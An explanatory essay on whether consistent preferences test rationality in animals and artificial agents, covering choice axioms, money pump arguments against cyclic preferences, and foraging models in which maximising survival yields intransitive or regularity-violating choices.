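# Consistent preferences as a test of rationality in animals and artificial agents

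## What consistent preferences are, and what they have to do with rationality

An agent has consistent preferences when all its choices fit a single ranking of the options, from most to least preferred. Most economists define rationality this way. Biologists borrowed the definition to study how animals forage, and researchers have since applied it to artificial agents, including language models (programs trained to produce text). The test is based on the idea that anything that pursues one goal well, such as money, energy or offspring, should choose as if it ranked its options by how well they serve that goal.

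Suppose a forager chooses between three foods, two at a time. It takes berries over seeds, seeds over grubs, and grubs over berries. There is no way to give each food a number, u, so that the forager always takes the food with the higher number. The first two choices require u(berries) > u(seeds) > u(grubs), but the third requires u(grubs) > u(berries). Measuring the forager's tastes more finely would not help, because the choices themselves form a cycle.

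This pattern is a cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) explains that whichever option an agent with such preferences considers, it prefers another one on offer. The forager's preferences therefore give it no basis for choosing when all three foods are available together. Some philosophers also make the money pump argument, that a trader could exploit such an agent for profit.

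### Preference as choice from a menu

A menu is the set of options offered at one choice. In the simplest usage, an agent prefers A to B if it takes A from the menu {A, B}. But real agents do not always make the same choice from the same menu. The economist John Hey had 53 people make the same hundred choices between pairs of gambles in each of five sessions, and paid them according to the results. On average they changed 11 per cent of their choices between the first session and the second, and no one made all the same choices in both. Because choices vary in this way, *Extending the Bounds of Rationality* (Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers, 2006), a review of research on human choice, defines preference by how often an agent takes each option. An agent prefers A to B if it takes A from {A, B} more than half the time, and is indifferent if it takes each exactly half the time.

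This definition does not refer to a mind. Some economists approve of that, and treat a preference as a summary of a pattern of choices. Their opponents, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls mentalists, hold that preferences are states of mind that help to cause choices, and that machines and plants can at most behave as though they had them. The definition by choice is practical because one can apply it to a worm or a program without first settling what goes on inside. But choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. If a forager leaves berries because it wrongly takes them for poisonous ones, an observer who sees only the choice may conclude that it dislikes berries.

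With shares in hand, one can state the conditions of consistency exactly.

Completeness means that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. A 70 to 30 split in its choices counts as a preference, and a 50 to 50 split as indifference. By this measure, an agent that always chooses something cannot violate completeness, since every share is above, below or exactly one half. But an agent may also pick at random because it has no view on how two things compare. The encyclopedia's example is a person who cannot say whether the loss of the Giza pyramids would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. Improving one option slightly can help distinguish this from indifference. If A and B split 50 to 50, and A with an extra berry beats plain A by 100 to 0, an indifferent agent should favour the improved A over B. If the split with B stays at 50 to 50,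 the agent has probably not ranked A and B at all.

Transitivity means that preferring A to B and B to C implies preferring A to C. An agent that takes A over B 70 per cent of the time, and B over C 65 per cent of the time, should take A over C more than half the time. If it takes A over C only 40 per cent of the time, its preferences form a cycle. Stricter versions set a minimum above half for how often the agent must take A over C, which matters when choices are noisy.

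If an agent's preferences over a finite list of options are complete and transitive, they can be represented by numerical scores. Each option's score is the number of options on the list that it is at least as good as, including itself. If the agent prefers A to B, then by transitivity A is at least as good as everything B is at least as good as. A is also at least as good as itself, while B is not at least as good as A, so A's score is higher. For a forager that prefers berries to seeds, seeds to grubs and berries to grubs, berries score 3, seeds 2 and grubs 1.

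The other conditions concern what happens when more options are added. For example, an agent might choose A 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent when only those two are available, and then be offered a third option, C.

Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that the preference between two options not depend on which other options are available. If an agent chooses A over B by 60 to 40 when only those two are available, it should still choose A more often than B when C is added, for instance by 45 to 35, with 20 for C.

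The constant-ratio rule is stricter because it requires A to stay ahead of B by the same ratio when C is added. If A and B were chosen 60 and 40 per cent of the time, a ratio of three to two, and C then takes 20 per cent, A must get 48 per cent and B 32 per cent.

Regularity requires that adding an option never raises the share of choices that an existing option receives. If option A receives 60 per cent of choices before option C is added, its share may then stay the same or fall, but a rise to 65 per cent violates regularity.

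Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, describe regularity as a weaker version of independence, while Rieskamp and colleagues state that neither condition implies the other. Both descriptions are defensible because they concern different versions of independence. Under the constant-ratio rule, A's new share is 60 per cent of whatever C leaves over, which can't exceed 60 per cent, so an agent that obeys the rule also obeys regularity. An agent can obey the version that concerns only the order of A and B and still violate regularity. Some invented results, all starting from 60 to 40, show how the three conditions can combine.

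| Shares after adding C (A / B / C) | Order of A and B kept | Constant ratio kept | Regularity kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 / 32 / 20 | yes | yes | yes |
| 45 / 35 / 20 | yes | no | yes |
| 65 / 25 / 10 | yes | no | no |
| 35 / 38 / 27 | no | no | yes |
| 35 / 45 / 20 | no | no | no |

Some of these conditions are more reasonable than others. In 1960 the economist Gerard Debreu described a music lover who usually chooses a recording of Beethoven's Eighth Symphony over one of the Debussy quartet. A shop then adds a second recording of the Eighth, by the same orchestra under another conductor, and the two recordings split the choices that had gone to the first. If the original split between Beethoven and Debussy was 60 to 40, the new one might be 30, 30 and 40, with Debussy in the lead. This breaks the constant-ratio rule and reverses the order, but it is hard to fault the music lover. Regularity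 still holds, because a new option that resembles an existing one takes choices from it without adding to any other option's share. A violation of regularity is therefore more telling than a violation of the constant-ratio rule. Experimenters often test for one by adding a decoy, an inferior option, to a menu and seeing whether it shifts choices between the others.

### Three meanings of rationality

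Consistency is only one of the things people mean by rationality. In a 2006 chapter for a volume on whether animals can be rational, the behavioural ecologist Alex Kacelnik argued that the question has no single answer because disciplines use the word "rational" differently, and he distinguished three meanings.

On his account, philosophers and psychologists ask how an agent arrived at its beliefs and whether it holds them for appropriate reasons. In this sense, someone who reasons carefully from misleading evidence is rational even if they go hungry as a result, while someone who reaches the right answer by luck is not.

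Economists look at an agent's choices and ignore its reasoning, so an agent has economic rationality if its choices are consistent, whatever it may be maximising. Biologists look at the results for reproduction. Behaviour has biological rationality if it maximises inclusive fitness over a relevant range of circumstances. Inclusive fitness counts an individual's effect on the spread of its genes, including the copies that its relatives carry. The range of circumstances is limited because an animal may do badly in conditions that its ancestors never met, as a moth does when it circles a street lamp.

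Veit (2024), in *What to make of intransitive preferences?*, objects that the first meaning is too narrow, since philosophers and psychologists care about the rationality of actions as well as beliefs. Even if we widen it to include decisions, as he does, it still differs from the other two. Veit argues more broadly that there is no single true theory of rationality, and that whether to assume transitivity depends on the purpose of the model. This seems right as a point about the word "rationality", but it doesn't settle the factual question of whether an agent that is rational in the biological sense will also be rational in the economic sense.

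The two senses differ because economic rationality places almost no limit on what an agent may want. Collins, in *Rationality*, an introductory text on behavioural economics, points out that a person could prefer less money to more, or favour sums divisible by seven, without violating completeness or transitivity. A forager that always took the food with the least energy would satisfy every condition above, even though it would starve.

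### Utility and fitness

Utility is a number assigned to each option so that preferred options have higher numbers. Nineteenth-century economists generally used the word to mean an amount of pleasure, and held that people preferred whatever gave them more of it. In the 1900s, Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, and argued that social scientists should study only the order in which people rank things. Economists then came to treat preference as the basic notion and utility as a way of representing it.

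Researchers infer an agent's utilities from its choices, so they cannot look up the utilities first and then check whether the agent acts on them. When only the order of preference matters, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 for berries, seeds and grubs describe the same forager as 900, 5 and 1. Preferences between gambles, which are also inferred from choices, narrow the numbers down further. In this usage, saying that an agent maximises utility means that its choices are consistent.

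How much consistency this takes depends on the kind of option. Transitive choices between pairs of single items are enough to rank those items, but consumers and worms also choose between quantities. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods*, a study of feeding in a laboratory roundworm, argues that either-or choices between pairs cannot show whether an agent prefers more of a good to less. According to the study, an agent must have this preference to maximise utility over goods.

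Fitness is an individual's expected genetic contribution to later generations relative to the rest of the population, though the exact measure varies between models. Unlike utility, it can be assessed without observing the animal's choices, for example by counting surviving offspring or calculating the risk of starvation on a given diet. The claim that an animal maximises fitness can therefore be false even when its choices are perfectly consistent, whereas the claim that it maximises utility cannot. In practice, researchers seldom measure fitness itself. Those who study foraging commonly use the rate of energy gain as a proxy, as Schuck-Paim and colleagues note, so a prediction may fail because the proxy is poor.

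Kacelnik inferred that an animal that consistently maximises fitness is also economically rational, because economic rationality requires only that it consistently maximise something. Let f(X) be the fitness that a forager can expect from taking option X, and suppose that it always takes the option with the highest f, so that f serves as its utility function. If f(A) is greater than f(B), and f(B) is greater than f(C), then f(A) is greater than f(C), so the forager's choices are transitive. Whether f(A) exceeds f(B) does not depend on C, so adding C to the menu cannot reverse its preference between A and B.

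The argument is valid, but it assumes an idealised agent. A strict maximiser with fixed values always takes the better food, and would sometimes take one and sometimes the other only if their values were exactly equal. Animals and people do split their choices, for example 60 to 40, so they are not strict maximisers with fixed values. Whether this variability changes how they rank the options or only adds noise to their choices is a further question. The argument also assigns each option a single number. If the value of berries depends on how hungry the forager is, or on what other foods are available, then f is no longer a function of the option alone, and choices made in different conditions may not be consistent with each other.

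In *Peacemaking among inconsistent rationalities?*, a reply to Kacelnik and his co-authors, Berg and Gigerenzer (2006) accept that biological rationality as Kacelnik defines it implies economic rationality. But they point to examples in his own chapter that seem to contradict this. Some animals, for instance, keep trying poorer food sources to find out whether these have improved, which is adaptive but makes their choices look intransitive. Berg and Gigerenzer conclude that conforming to the axioms is neither necessary nor sufficient for adaptive behaviour, and that researchers should spend less effort recording violations and more studying how animals and people actually decide.

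They illustrate the point with an example adapted from the economist Ariel Rubinstein. A shopper prefers item a to item b and b to c, but has no time to read a long catalogue and compares only the first and last items. If the catalogue lists c first, a second and b last, the shopper picks b. If it lists a first and c last, with b somewhere between, the shopper picks a. All three items were available both times, so the choices imply both that b ranks above a and that a ranks above b. The rule is quick and systematic, and it may do as well as a full search if reading takes enough time or effort.

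A defender of the inference can answer that the shopper is really choosing between ways of shopping, and that the forager that tries a poor patch gains information as well as food. The inconsistency may disappear once the description of the options includes search time and information. I think this answer succeeds, but it means that a cycle in an animal's choices no longer proves that the animal fails to maximise fitness, since the observer may have left out something that affects fitness. The inference predicts consistent choices only where the observer has correctly described the options and the agent's condition. Evidence can still count against this narrower claim, and the research on animals and artificial agents bears on whether maximisers do choose consistently, and on what has gone wrong when they appear not to.

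### The same state and the same options

Schuck-Paim and colleagues give the example of a diner who prefers lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream to coffee immediately after it, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later. These preferences appear to form a cycle like the forager's, but they do not make her irrational, because she was hungry at the first choice and full at the last.

Suppose that before dinner, lamb is worth 9 to her and ice cream 5. Straight after dinner, ice cream is worth 6 and coffee 4, and a few minutes later coffee is worth 5 and lamb 1. She takes the option with the higher number every time. The forager's choices led to a contradiction because each food had to keep the same number through all three choices, which makes sense only if the agent's state stays the same. An agent's state is its condition when it chooses, such as an animal's energy reserves or the text a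 language model has already received when it answers.

Holding an animal's state constant is hard. An experimenter needs many repeated choices to estimate how often the animal picks each option, and every choice that ends in a meal leaves it less hungry for the next. Animals also have to learn about the options by trying them, whereas people can be told about them. If one group of animals trains on a richer set of foods than another, the two groups may be in different condition when they are tested. Schuck-Paim and colleagues examined this possibility in starlings.

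The options must stay the same too, and adding or removing some can change the others. Suppose a guest takes a mango from a basket of many mangoes and one apple, but takes the apple when the basket holds one of each. Taking the apple from the first basket would have been rude because it was the last of its kind, but in the second basket that is true of both fruits. The available options can also give the chooser new information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a visitor who would rather stay at a friend's house for tea than go home, but who leaves when the friend offers a choice of tea or cocaine. The visitor was never going to choose cocaine, but the offer changed what the visitor knew about staying for tea.

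Allowances of this sort can go too far. Berg and Gigerenzer consider someone who picks an apple over an orange on Monday and the orange over the apple on Tuesday. If the fruits are labelled by day, an apple on Monday and an apple on Tuesday are different options, so the two choices cannot conflict. Any pair of choices could be excused in this way. A test of consistency is therefore informative only if the experimenter decides beforehand what counts as the same option and the same state. Any claim that one of these changed must also rest on evidence other than the choices themselves, such as a record of how much each animal has eaten.

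## The argument that inconsistent preferences can be exploited

Consistent preferences matter mathematically because an observer can describe an agent as maximising something only if its choices fit a single ranking. They also matter in practice, because a trader could take money, one swap at a time, from an agent whose preferences form a cycle and leave it holding what it had at the start.

### From a ranking to numbers

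The count used to score berries, seeds and grubs always gives a preferred option the higher score. If the agent is indifferent between two options, they get equal scores, because by transitivity both are at least as good as exactly the same options. Completeness ensures that the agent either prefers one option in a pair or is indifferent between them, so the scores reproduce its whole ranking of any finite list.

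Conversely, an agent that ranks options by a numerical score must have complete and transitive preferences, because one of any two numbers is at least as large as the other, and "at least as large as" is transitive. With infinitely many options, the count may be infinite, and the theorem needs a further condition.

The proof relies on transitivity of "at least as good as", which covers indifference as well as preference. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) describes a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but can tell one from three and prefers three. If the drinker cares only about taste, these preferences contain no cycle, but no scores fit them. One lump and two would need equal scores, as would two and three, but three would need a higher score than one.

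### Gambles

Foragers and investors seldom know exactly what a choice will bring. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out the conditions that preferences over gambles must meet for an agent to maximise expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. The preferences must be complete and transitive. They must also satisfy independence, which means that if the agent prefers gamble X to gamble Y, it also prefers any chance of X, with some third gamble Z otherwise, to the same chance of Y with Z otherwise. The last condition is continuity, which means that if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers some mixture of X and Z to Y, and Y to some other mixture of X and Z.

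Continuity makes it possible to measure how far apart the options are. If a forager prefers berries to seeds and seeds to grubs, we can give berries a utility of 1 and grubs 0. Offered a choice between seeds and a gamble that yields either berries or grubs, the forager should take the gamble when berries are nearly certain and the seeds when grubs are nearly certain. At some probability in between, it will be indifferent. If it is indifferent when the chance of berries is 70 per cent, seeds have a utility of 0.7.

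Under independence, an observer can replace seeds with that gamble wherever seeds appear. An even chance of seeds or grubs becomes a 35 per cent chance of berries with grubs otherwise, so the forager should prefer the same gamble with a 40 per cent chance of berries. Every gamble over the three foods reduces in this way to a single probability of getting berries, which is its expected utility. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 would no longer work, because they put seeds halfway between grubs and berries, and the forager values seeds more than that.

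An agent can satisfy transitivity and still violate continuity or independence. Continuity fails if some outcome is so bad that the agent would accept no chance of it, however small, for a modest gain. Independence fails more often. Gustafsson's example is someone who prefers a certain $1 million to an even chance of $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first pair with a one-in-three chance of getting nothing added to each option. The person may explain that once there is a risk of getting nothing either way, the larger prize is worth the extra risk. Many people find this reasonable, but no expected-utility function fits these preferences.

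An agent that satisfies all four axioms chooses as if it were maximising expected utility. But the theorem provides no reason to satisfy the axioms, and the money pump argument is meant to provide one.

### A cycle that costs money

Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes put forward the original example in 1955, and Gustafsson sets his version in a dean's office in that year. A candidate has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. He would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000, because the pay is much higher. He prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant post, because it carries more prestige for slightly less pay, and he prefers the full professorship to the associate post for the same reason. The dean charges him $20 for each change of contract. After three changes he is back to a full professorship at $5,000 and has lost $60, and the dean can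 repeat the cycle.

The candidate prefers the full professorship (A) to the associate post (B), B to the assistant post (C), and C to A. The dean leads him from A to C, from C to B, and from B back to A.

For this to work, the candidate's preferences must stay the same throughout. Someone who buys a coat in autumn and sells it in spring at a loss also ends up with the same possessions and less money, but has been warm all winter. Each change must also be worth more than $20 to the candidate, even after he has paid for the earlier ones. He must judge each offer without considering what the dean will propose next. And the dean must have all three contracts to offer, know what the candidate prefers and keep making offers.

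The candidate could try to avoid exploitation by refusing to pay anything. Gustafsson replies that anyone who strictly prefers one thing to another must prefer it by some margin, however small, and so would pay some fee to get it. This is plausible for people who care about money. For an animal or a program, the argument works only if there is something the agent values and can give up in small amounts.

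The dean can't exploit the coffee drinker who cares only about taste, because this drinker wouldn't pay any fee to change from one lump to two. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, observes that the classic pump does not defend transitivity as a whole, since it covers only cycles of strict preference. He regards an extension that Gustafsson published in 2010 as the most interesting attempt to cover the remaining cases. It replaces the options with gambles. Suppose someone draws a red, blue or green ball, and the colour determines how many lumps go into the drinker's cup.

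| Gamble | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 lumps | 1 lump | 2 lumps |
| Q | 1 lump | 2 lumps | 3 lumps |
| R | 2 lumps | 3 lumps | 1 lump |

With red, P gives the drinker three lumps instead of the one Q gives, which the drinker prefers. With blue or green, the two cups taste the same. If an agent should prefer a gamble that is never worse and sometimes better, the drinker should prefer P to Q. By the same reasoning, the drinker should prefer Q to R because of the outcome with green, and R to P because of the outcome with blue. These strict preferences form a cycle, so a trader can charge the drinker for each swap. This extension of the argument depends on the rule about gambles, which few people would reject.

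### How much a round can cost

A trader cannot charge more for a swap than the agent would pay for the preferred option. Let m(X, Y) be the most the agent would pay to have X instead of Y. The trader can then take at most m(C, A) + m(B, C) + m(A, B) in one round of the pump.

Suppose another coffee drinker also wants to cut down on sugar, and prefers fewer lumps whenever two cups taste the same. This drinker prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one. If the sweeter taste of three lumps is worth ten cents and avoiding each unnoticed lump is worth one cent, a full round of trades costs the drinker at most twelve cents, mostly for the switch from one lump to three, which is the only change the drinker can taste.

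When all the options in the cycle are nearly equal, every term in the sum is small. In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz retells an example with three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a blue and a green ball. The buyer prefers some shades to others, but only when he or she can tell them apart. Suppose we score the shades from 0 to 2 and the buyer notices only a difference of 2.

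| Box | Red ball | Blue ball | Green ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Z | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The buyer takes Y over X because only the blue balls look different, Z over Y because only the green balls do, and X over Z because only the red balls do. These preferences form a cycle, even though the scores for each box add up to 3. If each swap is worth a cent to the buyer, a round costs at most three cents, and a trader would need 10,000 swaps to collect $100. The threat of exploitation is therefore a weak reason to expect agents to avoid cycles among near-equal options, where errors do little harm.

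### An agent that looks ahead

In 1986 the philosopher Frederic Schick objected that a person who saw where the swaps were leading would refuse to trade. The objection is serious because losing money to someone better informed is no sign of irrationality. A money pump reveals a fault in the agent's preferences only if the agent knows the trader's whole plan from the start.

Such an agent can work backwards from the last offer, a method called backward induction. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) applies this method to a version of the pump in which only the last swap costs anything, say a dollar. The agent starts with A. The trader will offer C for A, then B for C, then A for B and a dollar, and any refusal ends the trading.

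If the agent held B, it would pay the dollar to get A. Accepting B would therefore leave it with A less a dollar, and it would rather keep C. So it takes C and turns down B. It ends up with something it prefers to A and has paid nothing.

An agent that picks a goal at the start still needs to predict its later choices. If it sets out to get B without predicting what it will do once it has B, it will get B and then pay the dollar for A.

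The escape depends on the trader giving up after a refusal. Rabinowicz showed in 1997 that a persistent trader can exploit even an agent that looks ahead. In his pump, the trader makes three offers in total, repeating any that the agent refuses, so the outcome depends only on how many swaps the agent makes. It keeps A if it makes no swaps, and ends with C after one, B after two, and A less a dollar after three. The agent prefers each of these outcomes to the one before, so it will accept the last offer, since nothing follows it. At the second offer, the agent knows it will accept the last one, so it also accepts, because refusing would leave it with one swap fewer. The same reasoning applies to the first offer. The agent therefore makes all three swaps and loses a dollar, even though it foresaw every step.

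To judge a refusal by backward induction, an agent has to assume that it would choose rationally afterwards, even if the refusal itself would be irrational. This assumption is a weakness of the method, because an agent that has just chosen irrationally has some reason to expect that it will do so again.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz avoid this difficulty with their Upfront Money Pump, in which accepting any offer ends the trading. The agent again starts with A. The trader first asks for a dollar in return for nothing. If the agent refuses, the trader offers B for A, and if it refuses again, C for A. The agent would accept that last offer. Refusing B would therefore lead to C, and since the agent prefers B to C, it would accept B. Refusing to pay the dollar would therefore lead to B, but the agent prefers A less a dollar to B. So it pays the dollar and keeps A, which it could have kept for nothing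 by refusing all three offers.

To see why this requires less of the agent, suppose that refusing to pay were rational. The agent would then still trust its own reasoning when the trader offered B, and would take B. But it prefers A minus a dollar to B, so refusing would not be rational. This argument does not depend on what the agent would expect of itself after a blunder. Tom Dougherty's *A Deluxe Money Pump* also answers the foresight objection, with dominance reasoning (choosing what does better whatever happens), though Gustafsson and Rabinowicz do not find his approach quite satisfactory.

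They also describe a version that costs the agent a million dollars. The agent must prefer A to B, B to C and C to A even when the preferred option costs one cent more, however high the prices are. The trader first offers A for $1,000,000.02, then B for $1,000,000.01, and so on down to C for one cent. By backward induction, the agent accepts the first offer, because it expects that if it refuses, it will buy B for only a cent less. But it must believe that the trader would otherwise go through about a hundred million offers, which would take more than three years at one a second. Its preferences must also stay cyclic even when it imagines itself a million dollars poorer.

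These pumps show that foresight alone doesn't protect an agent with cyclic preferences, but not that such an agent is likely to lose anything. Gustafsson says explicitly that he isn't trying to show that a loss is likely. He thinks an agent's rationality shouldn't depend on whether it happens to meet a clever trader, so the pump only has to be possible. This is a reasonable position about rationality, but it gives a biologist little reason to expect consistent choices from a starling, since starlings never meet traders who could exploit them through a planned series of offers.

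### An agent that keeps to a plan

The philosopher Edward McClennen proposed a different defence in 1990. A resolute agent considers every outcome it could reach, picks an acceptable one, and then carries out the plan that leads there. The candidate in the dean's office might decide to change contracts twice and stop, which would leave him an associate professor and $40 poorer. When the dean offers the last change, he turns it down, although at the start he would have preferred to be a full professor and $60 poorer. McClennen explains that adopting the plan changes how the agent judges the later choices. In the Upfront Money Pump, a resolute agent can refuse to pay the dollar and hold out for whichever option it has decided on.

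To be resolute, an agent must find some outcome acceptable when it considers them all together. Rabinowicz calls a cycle benign if the agent can make a reasonable choice from all the options at once, and vicious if it cannot. An agent with a vicious cycle cannot be resolute because it has no acceptable plan to follow.

Rabinowicz also denies that rationality requires resolve. He regards keeping to a plan as a useful form of self-control, but thinks rationality no more requires it than it requires a husband and wife to agree. Suppose that a wife prefers Y to X and X to Z, while her husband prefers Z to Y, and they share their belongings. A trader gives the wife Y for X, the husband Z for Y, and the wife X for Z, and charges a fee each time. Neither spouse has cyclic preferences, and each swap is reasonable for the person who makes it. One person's choices at different times may be no better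 coordinated than the couple's.

Gustafsson agrees that an agent should not be bound by its earlier plan. He assumes that a choice should depend only on what the agent can still get, and treats a missed chance to keep A without paying as a sunk cost. But he draws the opposite conclusion, that the agent's preferences must be at fault, since it cannot rationally escape the pump by sticking to a plan. He uses related pumps to defend completeness and independence, but for continuity he finds only something close to a money pump. The claim that agents with incomplete preferences can be exploited has become important in arguments about artificial agents.

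Planning also complicates the test of consistency. If preferring an option just means choosing it, the resolute candidate prefers the associate post to the full professorship, because he turned down the last change. An experimenter who offered him isolated pairs of contracts would find a cycle in his choices, but might not find one after telling him the whole sequence beforehand.

### Whether exploitation proves irrationality

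Rabinowicz, who built the first money pump against far-sighted agents, does not think it proves that cyclic preferences are irrational. He compares it with a way of exploiting someone who has good reason to distrust their own future beliefs. Suppose a person fears being brainwashed into being too sceptical about some claim. They think there is a one-in-five chance that they will later consider the claim 50 per cent likely. Their present estimate of the claim's probability, on the assumption that this will happen, is 75 per cent.

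A bookmaker sells them two bets at prices they consider fair. The first costs $1 and pays $5 if they become sceptical. The second costs $15 and pays $20 if the claim is true, with a refund if they do not become sceptical. If they do not become sceptical, they lose $1 on the first bet and get their money back on the second. If they become sceptical, they gain $4 on the first bet, but now value the second at only $10 and sell it back at that price, losing $5. They lose $1 overall in either case, even though they were sensible to expect the brainwashing to distort their judgement.

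Rabinowicz acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because the person in his example expects their judgement to get worse, while an agent with cyclic preferences expects its preferences to stay the same. His more general point, that we can judge a preference by its grounds as well as its consequences, still holds. Someone who compares ornaments by the differences they can see may have good grounds for every choice in the cycle.

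*Rational choice* goes further and defines rationality in a way that permits cycles. An agent is irrational, on this definition, if its choices could lead to an outcome it would not have accepted from the full set of possible outcomes. The essay gives the example of someone who will take one volt of pain for two dollars, and a second volt for two dollars more, but would rather have neither than two volts for four dollars. Their preferences form a cycle. But if they would accept any of the three outcomes when offered all of them together, they have nothing to regret whichever one they end up with. An agent that pays a dollar to keep A is still irrational under this definition if it would never choose that outcome when it could have A for free. An agent with cyclic preferences can be rational if it avoids such outcomes.

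Other critics question whether transitivity is a norm at all. In 1993 the economist Paul Anand challenged three defences of it, which Veit reviews. The philosopher John Broome had defended transitivity as a matter of logical consistency. Anand replied that preferring A to B, B to C and C to A involves no contradiction unless we also assume that preferences stay the same when options are added or removed.

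Defenders can answer by describing the options more fully. Fumagalli (2025), in *Standard rationality versus inclusive rationality*, considers someone who chooses an apple over a banana, a banana over a cake and a cake over an apple. There is no cycle if an apple offered against a banana is a different option from an apple offered against a cake. As with the fruits labelled by day, relabelling needs a limit, and Fumagalli would allow it only for factors that can plausibly affect the agent's preferences. Gustafsson is stricter and counts two outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference. He considers someone who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to mountaineering, but who goes mountaineering when the only alternative is staying at home, because staying would be cowardly. It is rational to care about cowardice, so staying at home instead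 of visiting Rome is a different option from staying at home instead of mountaineering. The rule gives sensible results in this case, but it requires a judgement about what is worth wanting, which the economists' definition of rationality was supposed to leave to the agent.

Anand also rejected an argument by Donald Davidson, who compared preference with length. If "longer than" were not transitive, we could not measure length with numbers, and Davidson thought we should interpret "preferred to" in the same way. Anand compared preference with sports results instead. A team low in the rankings may have the right players to beat the champions, and nobody considers that a paradox. Veit concludes that both sides are relying on metaphors. But the metaphors suggest something researchers can check. Preferences should be transitive if each option has a value of its own, as a food has an energy content,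 but they may not be if an option's value depends on what it is compared with.

The remaining defence is the money pump. Veit reports the objection that it assumes preferences stay fixed for a lifetime, which rationality does not require. This objection is weak because the pumps described above need preferences to stay fixed for only three offers. The economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman make the better objection that intransitive preferences may do no harm where there is no bookmaker to exploit them. Fumagalli replies that people who act on such preferences still often do worse than they would with transitive ones. He cites Gustafsson's book to support the claim that people tend to incur losses, but in it Gustafsson disclaims any such conclusion about what is likely to happen. Finding out whether intransitive preferences do harm without anyone to exploit them requires looking at how particular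 agents live.

Fumagalli has another argument that doesn't depend on losses. He cites evidence that people are willing to revise intransitive choices once they realise the choices are intransitive, which suggests that they accept transitivity as a standard for themselves. This is good evidence about people, but it doesn't carry over to animals because they can't be asked to reconsider their choices.

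In 1991 the decision theorist Peter Fishburn expected general and elegant alternatives to transitivity to win acceptance. No single replacement has emerged, and introductory textbooks still assume transitivity after seventy years of criticism. Veit takes this as support for his pluralism and concludes that economists should keep a variety of models and stop looking for one that covers everything.

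This is sound advice for someone choosing a model, but it leaves open whether a particular agent would be better off without its cyclic preferences. We can answer that once we know what the agent is trying to achieve and what situations it meets. Veit takes this approach in his own strongest objection to the money pump, arguing that choices that look intransitive one at a time can be part of a strategy that maximises fitness. If so, a forager that gave up its cyclic preferences to avoid being exploited by traders would leave fewer descendants.

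## Models in which maximising fitness produces inconsistent choices

Veit's claim that cyclic choices can maximise fitness seems to contradict Kacelnik's inference that a fitness maximiser chooses consistently. Kacelnik assigns each option X one number, f(X), the fitness an animal can expect from taking it. Between 2007 and 2014, a group at the University of Bristol published three models in which no such number exists. In these models, an option's value depends on the other options available, because they affect what the animal can eat later.

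### An unchosen option as insurance

Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization*, model an animal that maximises its chance of survival and whose best choice depends on its energy reserves. They use dynamic programming, a form of backward induction, to find the best choice at each level of reserves. The animal's future prospects depend on all the options it has now, including any it doesn't take. An option can therefore serve as insurance that the animal uses only after a run of bad luck.

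A simpler case, with invented numbers, shows how insurance can produce a cycle. Suppose a forager must eat once in the next two days or starve. It visits one food source a day until it has eaten, then hides in safety. The same sources are available on both days. Source A is safe but has food only 20 per cent of the time. At source B, a predator kills the forager 15 per cent of the time, and if the forager survives, it finds food half the time. At source C, a predator kills the forager 20 per cent of the time, but if the forager survives, it always finds food.

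If the forager is still hungry on day two, its chance of survival is 0.2 at A, 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425 at B, and 0.8 at C. It chooses the available option with the highest chance, which we call h. Its chance of survival on day one is therefore 0.2 + 0.8h if it chooses A, 0.85 × (0.5 + 0.5h) if it chooses B, and 0.8 if it chooses C.

| Menu | h | A on day one | B on day one | C on day one | Best choice |
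|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | 42.5% | 54% | 60.6% | – | B |
| {B, C} | 80% | – | 76.5% | 80% | C |
| {C, A} | 80% | 84% | – | 80% | A |
| {A, B, C} | 80% | 84% | 76.5% | 80% | A |

The forager's choices form a cycle, because it takes B over A, C over B, and A over C. A is better than B only if h is above 60 per cent. When C is available, the forager can try A, the safe source, first, because it can fall back on C if it finds nothing. Without C, a hungry second day is so dangerous that the forager should accept some risk at B straight away.

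The cycle disappears on day two, when there is no later day to insure against. The forager then ranks C over B and B over A, whatever the menu. In Houston and colleagues' own model, the cycle also depends on the animal's state, appearing when reserves are between 15 and 38 units. A limited range makes sense, since an animal about to starve can't wait, and one with very large reserves needs little insurance.

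In the last row of the table, adding C to {A, B} raises A's share of the forager's choices from 0 to 100 per cent, which violates regularity. Trimmer (2013) gives a case of this kind in *Optimal behaviour can violate the principle of regularity*. He specifies three options, each with a probability of death and a probability of food, and sets limits on the animal's reserves. At some levels of reserves, the optimal strategy is to take B from {A, B} but A from {A, B, C}. This is a stronger result than Debreu's example of the music lover, which does not violate regularity.

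Trimmer considers both options that stay available and options that may not. The difference matters because an option can serve as insurance only if it will still be available later. Suppose that in the two-day example C is available on day one but never on day two. The forager then chooses C from any menu that includes it and B from {A, B}, so its choices fit a single ranking again.

Maximising survival also makes the value of a gamble depend on need. Suppose a bird can have eight units of food for certain or an even chance of four or twelve. If it needs ten units to live through the night, only the gamble can save it. If it needs six, the certain meal is better. A bird that maximised its average intake would be indifferent in both cases, because both options average eight.

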